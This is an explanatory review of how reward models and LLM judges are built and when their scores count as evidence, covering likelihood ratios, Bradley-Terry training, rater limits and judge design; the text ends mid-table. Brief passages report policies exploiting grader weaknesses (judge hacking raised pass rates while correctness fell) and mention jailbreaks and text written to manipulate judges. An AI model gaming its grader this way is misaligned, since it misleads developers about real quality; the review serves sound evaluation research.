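# Whether reward models and LLM judges give reliable evidence about AI outputs

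## What learned graders are, and when a score is evidence

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Some outputs don't need one, because a short program can check a sum or run code against its tests. But much of what people ask of language models has no answer key, and having people read every summary or medical explanation is slow and expensive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe grading by language model as the dominant way to evaluate language models, with hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

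Learned graders are either reward models or large language model (LLM) judges. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual recipe, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, people or automated methods pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. An LLM judge receives the prompt, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns its verdict as text, such as "pass", "7 out of 10" or "answer B is better". Some judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and give a verdict on each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these verdicts into one number by dividing the total weight of the criteria the answer meets by the sum of the positive weights.

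Developers and researchers report the scores as evaluation results, such as the share of a system's answers that pass. They also use the scores to choose among answers. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers to one prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Malik and colleagues tested reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt.

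The third use is training. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many rounds. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a policy trained to maximize an imperfect reward can end up exploiting the reward's weaknesses.

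### How much a pass tells

A score is evidence for a claim to the extent that the same score would be less likely if the claim were false. The simplest case has a grader that passes or fails each output, and outputs that are either good or bad by some standard outside the grader, such as an answer key or careful human marking. Two rates then describe the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Together they give the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is how many times likelier a pass is for a good output than for a bad one:

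likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The odds that an output is good after it passes are the odds before the verdict multiplied by the ratio. If sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. When half of a system's outputs are good, a pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability from 50% to 75%. When only a fifth are good, a pass raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to 43%, so an output that passes is still more likely to be bad than good.

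Now suppose that a developer trains the system against this grader until 80% of its bad outputs pass, while good outputs pass as often as before. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and a pass moves a 50% prior only to 53%. Counts per 100 outputs show where the numbers come from:

| Outputs graded | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Chance that a passed output is good | Chance that a failed output is good |
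|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good, 50 bad; 30% of bad ones pass | 45 | 15 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 20 good, 80 bad; 30% of bad ones pass | 18 | 24 | 43% | 3% |
| 50 good, 50 bad; 80% of bad ones pass | 45 | 40 | 53% | 33% |

Doctors have long interpreted diagnostic tests this way. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide in which a ratio above 10 is large and often conclusive, one between 2 and 5 is small, and one between 1 and 2 is minimal. The example grader starts out as a weak test and ends up providing almost no evidence.

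A fail can be much stronger or weaker evidence than a pass, because it has its own likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, marked constructed science answers against ten-item checklists, and it was known whether each item was present. The judge accepted 10.4% of absent items and rejected 0.1% of present ones. A pass therefore has a ratio of about 9.6, although uncertainty in the false-accept rate means it could be anywhere from about 6 to 18. A fail has a ratio of about 0.001, which makes it almost conclusive evidence that the item is absent.

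The ratio also depends on the outputs being graded. In medicine, *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* lists the setting, earlier tests and the patients' age and sex among the things that shift a test's ratio. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same with a judge of 3 billion parameters marking solutions to school maths problems. Wang set the pass mark so that 80% of right answers passed. At that mark, 26.5% of a small policy's wrong answers passed, a ratio of 3.0, compared with 35.9% for a somewhat larger policy, a ratio of 2.2. Wang then trained the small policy on the judge's scores. Late in training, 86% of its wrong answers passed, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16 even if every right answer had passed.

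### Four claims that a score may have to support

People draw at least four kinds of conclusions from graders' scores, and a grader can be good enough for one kind but useless for another.

The most direct claim a score can support is that a particular output is good. How well it supports that claim depends on the ratio between the rates at which the judge passes good and bad outputs, how common good outputs were to begin with, and how much harm a mistake would do. *D3-Gym* (2026), a project that builds tasks for AI systems doing data analysis, used a judge to decide which task outputs to keep. On 52 outputs labeled by one human annotator, the judge passed 87% of the good outputs and none of the bad ones. This suits a filter, since discarding some good outputs does little harm. But the sample held only twenty-odd bad outputs, so zero false passes is compatible with a true rate of up to about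 13%. At that rate the ratio would be about 7, whereas the ratio in the sample is infinite.

A claim about how often a system is right requires knowing both of the grader's error rates, but it doesn't require any single verdict to be trustworthy. The error rates matter because the outputs that pass include bad ones the grader wrongly passed. If a system is right 20% of the time, the example grader passes 0.9 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 42% of its outputs, more than double the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the two error rates on human-labelled cases. An evaluator can then use them to work back from the pass rate to the true one.

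A grader that gives inaccurate scores can still rank two systems correctly if it makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose system A is right 50% of the time and system B 40%. The example grader passes 60% of A's outputs and 54% of B's, so the gap shrinks but A still ranks higher. If B's wrong answers are more fluent than A's, and half of them pass instead of 30%, B's pass rate rises to 66% and the grader ranks B above A.

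Real judges show both outcomes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges re-decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. They compared nine systems in 33 pairings, and the human votes gave a clear winner in 23 of these. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed poorly with individual votes. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet it picked the right winner in 22 of the 23 pairings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 and was right on seven, no better than chance. Part of the low agreement on single contests probably comes from the voters, since each contest has only one user's vote. That kind of noise averages out over many contests, but Luna's errors did not.

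A good record on comparisons can also make a grader look more reliable than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a judge's ranking will correlate more easily with a human ranking when there are many systems and they differ widely. Practitioners usually want to know which of two strong systems is slightly better, or whether a small change to one system helped, and a high correlation across widely different systems is little evidence that the judge can detect such small differences.

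The last claim is that training is improving the model. Testing it means comparing the model's scores before and after training, but the later version has been trained on scores from the same grader. In the run described above, Wang also had the judge mark the small policy's answers to problems kept out of training. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

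Success in one use is therefore weak evidence of success in another. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. The scores were much less predictive when they trained policies with 17 reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers helped little because they and the policy had been trained from different starting models, even though both starting models were fine-tuned versions of the same base model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites other experiments in which more accurate reward models did not yield better language models after training.

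### Reliability and validity

Reliability means the grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same thing again. Validity means the score supports the claim someone draws from it. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but always wrong.

LLM judges are often consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 of them. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated grading, yet both were swayed by the order of the answers. Every pair was shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but the actual shares were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. The high self-agreement is also less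 impressive than it sounds because the researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. In Han and Kim's study, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict each time on all the contests it judged three times, but its kappa with the human votes was 0.30.

Unreliability is also a problem, but an easier one to manage. Random errors in individual verdicts largely cancel out over many outputs, so a noisy grader may still compare two systems well. Grading more outputs does not reduce a consistent bias.

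Some reliability figures barely describe the grader. One is KR-20, a statistic that evaluators have begun to borrow from educational testing, which measures how consistent the items on a checklist are with one another. Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true answers, which contain no grading errors, so the figure mostly reflects the test material rather than the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the graded answers were.

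Psychological testing offers an account of validity that suits these cases. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". Messick named two ways for that meaning to fail. A test can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, as a rubric for medical answers does if it has no line for dangerous advice. Or it can pick up something irrelevant, as a grader does when it scores longer answers higher whatever they contain. On this view, a judge can only be valid for a particular use. A grader that marks every manuscript exactly two points too high still ranks them correctly, but its scores are no use with a fixed cut-off. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) accordingly distinguishes agreement on the average mark, on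 each paper's mark and on the order of papers, and treats each as support for a different interpretation of the scores.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned the idea into a procedure. One writes out the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion or decision, finds the assumptions most open to doubt, and collects evidence on those. Suppose a company's new chatbot wins 55% of comparisons against the old one, according to an LLM judge, and the company wants to release it because customers will find it more helpful. The company is assuming that 55% is more than luck, that the judge errs equally on both chatbots, that its verdicts match what customers would call helpful, and that the test prompts resemble what customers ask. Re-running the judge doesn't test any of the last three assumptions. The usual check doesn't cover the whole chain either. Chehbouni,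 Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, observe that people who use LLM judges typically validate them by correlation with some reference measure, which captures only one aspect of validity.

Theorists dispute this account. Borsboom instead judges validity by whether a real attribute causes the scores, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that Messick and Kane offer too little help with abstract capabilities such as reasoning. Kane's procedure still suits someone deciding whether to act on a score, because that person needs to examine the argument from the score to the action.

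A sensible order of work is to start with how the grader was built, because its training labels or instructions limit what a high score can mean. The evaluator then looks for biases the grader picked up from that material, and afterwards measures its agreement with human raters. A grader can agree with raters for the wrong reasons, so the next step is to improve or spoil outputs on purpose and see whether its verdicts change to match. The evaluator can then use human labels to correct the reported figures for the grader's known errors. Selecting outputs by score and training on scores come last because both change the outputs, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs may no longer hold.

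## How a reward model is trained, and what its score means

A reward model learns from preference pairs (two answers to a prompt, one marked as better), so its score is a prediction about comparisons. A high score means that the answer resembles answers that were marked as better. The method was used to train simulated robots before it was used for chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes using it to teach them behaviors that are hard to write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward, and about an hour of feedback was enough for a new behavior.

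*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. Its three stages became the usual pipeline: fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations, training a reward model on comparisons, then training the language model against the reward model.

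### From comparisons to a number

The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun gives an example preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was right, fuller or more careful, but the label is the same whatever the reason.

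The developer then takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer. That layer normally turns an internal summary of the text, a list of several thousand numbers, into probabilities for the next word. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, and gave the new layer random starting weights. Training usually adjusts the whole network, but the reward model keeps much of what the base model had learned, including some of its leanings.

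To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. The formula also follows from a simple account of how people compare answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out this account, in which each answer has a fixed quality and a rater perceives the true difference in quality plus random error from a bell-shaped logistic distribution.

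Training searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. In practice it minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

| Chosen answer's score minus rejected answer's | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
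| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Suppose the untrained model scores the Zuma answer 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer −0.5. The gap is −1, so the model assigned a probability of only 27% to the user's choice, the Ramaphosa answer. The update raises the Ramaphosa score and lowers the Zuma score. The last column gives the strength of this adjustment, which equals one minus the predicted probability of the user's choice, so pairs that the model already predicts well hardly change the model.

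A careless label can badly distort training under this loss. If the reward model scores the better answer 10 points higher and the rater clicks the wrong button, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and caps the loss at about 3.

The chess analogy is imperfect because a player's rating comes from many games, whereas a given answer may appear in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory of when such ratings converge on the truth does not carry over directly to reward models, because one network produces every score.

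### Why scores on different prompts are not comparable

Take a trained reward model and add 10 to the score of every answer to one particular prompt. Every gap on that prompt stays the same, so every predicted preference and the loss stay the same too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the general case as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y. The comparisons contain no evidence about C(x), because raters only ever compared answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on a legal question and a score of 1 on a cooking question therefore do not show that the legal answer is better, or even that it is good.

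The constant C(x) does not affect some uses of the score. Best-of-n selection compares answers to one prompt, so the constant cannot change the winner. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same theoretical best policy whatever the constants are. Two systems can also be compared by average score if they answer the same prompts, because C(x) cancels when one system's score on a prompt is subtracted from the other's. For example, if A scores 3 and −4 on two prompts while B scores 2 and −4.5, A leads by 0.75 on average.

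A fixed cut-off, such as "show the user any answer that scores above zero", may pass poor answers on one topic and block good ones on another. Comparing average scores over two different sets of prompts has the same problem. Some ways of combining reward models do too. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constants.

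Developers can set the constants by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which sets one overall zero point but doesn't change the differences between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each training pair's two scores towards zero. A positive score then means roughly "better than the usual answers to this prompt", so a wrong answer can score above zero if the usual answers are all wrong.

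In practice the constants are not entirely arbitrary, because a network tends to give similar scores to similar text. Whether that makes scores comparable depends on the data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) would call a comparison between a poem's score and a program's "not grounded" if raters had compared poems only with poems and code only with code. Someone who needs a cut-off should collect outputs of known quality from the prompts in question and fit a curve that maps each score to the share of outputs that are good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a calibration layer and considers it necessary for jobs such as safety filtering, because a single raw score is not a probability.

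### What the size of a gap means

On a single prompt, the gap between two responses' scores measures how lopsided the raters' vote was, rather than how much better one response is. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% probability that a rater chooses A, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90 choose A, the gap is about 2.2.

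The score therefore leaves out how much the raters cared. If 60 of 100 raters find A better by 1 point on some scale of benefit, and the other 40 find B better by 10 points, the average benefit favors B by 3.4 points, but the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. The scores would differ by the same amount if the 60 cared intensely and the 40 barely at all, or if all 100 raters were unsure and each had a 60% chance of choosing A.

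Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case where this does harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

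With more than two answers, pooling raters' preferences can lead a reward model to score one answer above another that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when the data cover all pairs evenly, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of its rivals. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each rival by 60% of raters, for an average of 0.6. B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by 100%, for an average of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have scored above B, so a score depends partly on which other answers the developer collected.

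The same thing happens when raters follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input didn't show which instruction a rater had followed. They trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and the range was wider where the two aims conflicted. Treating answers with uncertain scores cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

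Even reading a score gap as a share of votes needs care, because most datasets hold only one label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the network's tendency to give similar answers similar scores limits the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ordinary training on simulated raters whose strength of preference was known, and the learned gaps tracked the true strengths to some degree. Adding the raters' response times, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, gave equally good results with 61–83% of the data.

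In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested real reward models on prompts with four answers, only one of which was right. They turned the four scores into probabilities and compared these with how often the highest-scoring answer was right. More accurate models tended to give probabilities closer to these rates, though the link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is less reliable on these tasks because one small mistake makes an answer entirely wrong.

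### What raters could detect

A reward model is trained to predict which answer raters choose, so correctness affects its score only to the extent that it affected their choices. Suppose one of two answers contains a subtle error. If 20% of raters notice the error and the rest choose at random, the right answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher. If the wrong answer also sounds more confident, and 70% of the raters who miss the error prefer it, the right answer's share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer about 0.24 higher. Adding more raters of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not reverse the ranking.

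Better tools for raters do help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of having people check preference data, using the resulting reward models' average scores on a set of benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs, and by 3.2 under a full protocol in which they searched the web for facts and had code run. Each method used a different sample of data, and models trained on those samples before anyone checked them differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain may therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than the differences between samples.

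The source of the labels therefore belongs in any description of what a score means:

| Who or what supplied the labels | What a higher score predicts | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | The choice of a briefed non-specialist | Errors that take expertise or time to find |
| Experts | The choice of a specialist | Whatever the specialist had no time to check |
| Users' thumbs-up | Approval from users who bother to vote | Users who rarely vote; errors that surface later |
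| Another AI model | The choice of that model | Errors that the model makes consistently |
| Checked answers | Passing the check | Everything outside the check, such as bad reasoning behind a right result |

Crowd workers' choices depend heavily on their instructions. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in an earlier project gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, they trained their own labelers closely, and those labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If researchers split in the same proportion on every pair of summaries, 73% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, or a score gap of 1.65. Even careful, well-briefed people therefore disagree a good deal, and the reward model averages over their disagreement.

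A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it doesn't fit naturally into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses comparisons. A developer can train a model to predict the vote directly, or build pairs from answers with different votes. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that a model trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a text is toxic or factual, has no free constant for each prompt. Its scores can therefore be compared across prompts, although they still reflect mistakes in the labels.

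Many reward models are trained on labels from several sources. *IdeaReward* (2026), a reward model for research ideas, was trained on 19,670 preference pairs. Some labels came from conference reviews, and some from which paper received more citations. Others came from LLM judges, which compared human ideas with AI ideas, or ideas from strong and weak AI models. The model's single score therefore combines three different qualities: reviewers' approval, later influence and LLM judges' preferences. Their weights depend partly on how many pairs of each kind were available.

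### Scoring steps, and scoring without a reward model

Unlike the models described so far, which score a whole answer, a process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics or logic. Its training labels mark each step as right or wrong, or estimate how often solutions that continue from that step succeed. The step scores can show where a solution goes wrong, but the user must still choose how to combine them. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all are right is about 60%. Taking the lowest step score instead would give 95%. Both are reasonable summaries, but they would rank long and short solutions differently.

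Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. It starts from the reinforcement-learning problem with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. For any reward, the policy that solves this problem gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Solving for the reward gives

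r(x, y) = β log(policy's probability of y / reference model's probability of y) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is another prompt-specific constant, so it cancels when the formula goes into the Bradley-Terry model. Training on the resulting loss adjusts the language model's own probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%. For a predicted preference of 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities must change by a factor of about 22,000, which is a shift of only around 5% per word over a 200-word answer.

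Anyone can use a DPO-trained model and its reference model as a grader. The score depends on the raters and the prompt, just as an ordinary reward does. According to *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), the score is also limited by how well the language model has learned to write such texts, because it is computed from the probabilities of generating them, and it may be less accurate on answers from other sources.

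### How leading open reward models are built

Developers of recent open reward models have mostly kept the old Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series has eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and all use the plain version of this loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the main series on 26 million of them.

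The team first ran a cycle eight times. People checked a small "gold" set of pairs under the protocol described above, and several LLMs labeled a larger "silver" set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those the model got wrong. The LLMs labeled these new pairs in the next round. The cycle yielded about a million pairs.

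No human checked the remaining millions of pairs. If the preference of the best reward model so far matched a pair's existing label, the team left the pair unchanged. Otherwise, the team had the LLMs judge it. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the data for consistency.

Their experiments suggest that checking the preference pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept raising scores. In one test, curation by LLMs alone added 0.1 points, and human curation produced a gain of 2.3 over the starting model. An experimental model that also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without them. This implies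 that many public preference labels marked the worse response as the better one.

This kind of filtering either removes a pair that would have split human raters 60 to 40 or gives it a single label that several models agree on. The score gap is therefore probably closer to a prediction of which answer a panel of LLMs would choose after seeing some human judgments on similar cases than to an estimate of the share of human votes.

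## How an LLM judge is built, and what its verdict means

An LLM judge writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the token in the place reserved for the grade becomes the grade. Unlike a reward model's score, which comes from a formula for predicting comparisons, a judge's "7" gets its meaning from what the model learned to write in training, the instructions, and how the evaluator turns the reply into a number.

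### Prompting a general model

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with a grading prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early argument for trusting one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They argued that its verdicts should resemble human ones because developers had usually already trained such models on human preferences.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical judge prompt. The prompt marks where the answer begins and ends, and the judge scores the answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. The judge must put precise execution of the user's instruction first, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. It must also treat including more or less than the user asked for as a fault, and have a very low opinion of any text written to manipulate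 it. Each rule reflects a decision about what counts as good, so an evaluator who values thorough answers might drop the rule against extra content, and the same answers would then get different marks.

The model's developers trained it to predict text and then to be a helpful assistant, not to use this particular scale, so its mark is the reply that such an assistant would probably give when asked for a grade. *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building judges, points out that the main advantage of this approach is flexibility. A new task needs only a new prompt. But the prompt does not fully control the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews experiments in which judges departed from the prompt's definition of a criterion, or mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance, so a high mark for relevance may partly reflect fluent prose.

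### Marking one answer or comparing two

An LLM judge can grade pointwise, scoring one answer on its own, or pairwise, comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Pairwise judges can sometimes also declare a tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

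Comparing every pair of answers takes much more computation as the number of answers grows, because n answers need n marks but form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Liu and colleagues trained policies on eight answers per prompt, which require eight marks or 28 comparisons. With a pairwise judge, they rewarded each answer by the share of the other seven it beat, and training took about six times as long as with separate marks.

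Comparing two answers can reveal a difference too small to change the mark either would get separately. Zheng and colleagues also expected comparisons to change less than marks when an evaluator switches to another judge model. But comparing two long texts at once is harder for the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both formats on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. At its best settings, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy with direct comparisons and 88.0% with separate marks. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, did better with separate marks, reaching 79.3% compared with 74.2% for direct comparisons.

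A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how much better the winner is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and score every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, although 13.6% of the repeated comparisons went against the majority verdict. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the scores averaged above 9, which left little room for a gap. The scores may therefore have missed some real differences, but a single "A is better" from these judges is weak evidence that A is much better.

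### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge without an answer key must rely on what it learned in training, and a confident wrong answer can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, accepted wrong answers to math problems in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to elementary problems it could solve when asked directly. Asking it to reason first reduced the failures to six, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to three.

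References also help with open-ended tasks if the prompt explains how to use them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judges on five sets of human-labeled comparisons, using reference answers written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. With the researchers' own prompt and no references, the judges averaged 73.7% accuracy. With an existing prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on using it, they averaged 74.0%. Accuracy rose to 79.1% with the researchers' new prompt, which told the judges to check facts against the reference and consider how closely each answer matched its quality. The judges also agreed with one another more often, but a shared reference would increase agreement even if it were wrong.

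When a judge is given a reference answer, its verdict depends on both that reference and the judge's own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with incorrect ones and giving judges answers that matched the incorrect ones. Grading became much less reliable across many models because the judges fell back on what they had learned in training instead of following the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. It matters most for new or specialized facts, where the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges given only a reference tend to give low marks to correct answers that the reference leaves out.

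### From text to a number

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Most evaluators keep only the mark the judge writes, but the probabilities show how close it came to writing another one. The expected score uses all of them:

expected score = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a possible mark and p(x) is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed marks add up to one. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 10% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and gives answer B a 20% chance of a 5, 30% of a 6 and 50% of a 7. The most probable mark is 7 for both, but A's expected score is 7.3 and B's is 6.3. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes more generally that taking the most probable mark gives the same score to answers that the judge would otherwise distinguish.

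The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no":

p(YES) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

If a judge gives "yes" tokens a total probability of 0.54 and "no" tokens 0.36, its score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The written verdict would be "yes" whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99. The 0.6 is the chance that this judge answers "yes" to this prompt, given that it answers "yes" or "no". It needs the same calibration as a reward model's score before it can be read as the chance that the answer is correct.

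Wang and colleagues compared the average of the distribution with its most probable value in 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test, and the average was more accurate in 92. They also found that asking for a short explanation before the mark narrows the distribution, because the mark then follows from the explanation's conclusion. With Llama 3.1 8B marking single answers, the explanation lowered the accuracy of the distribution's average on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%. An evaluator can recover some of the lost spread by sampling several explanations and averaging their marks, but that multiplies the computation needed.

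### The choice of scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 7 out of 10 means the same as 3.5 out of 5. Six LLMs and 12 graduate students marked 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one set is consistently higher.

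| Scale | Agreement between average human and average LLM mark | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
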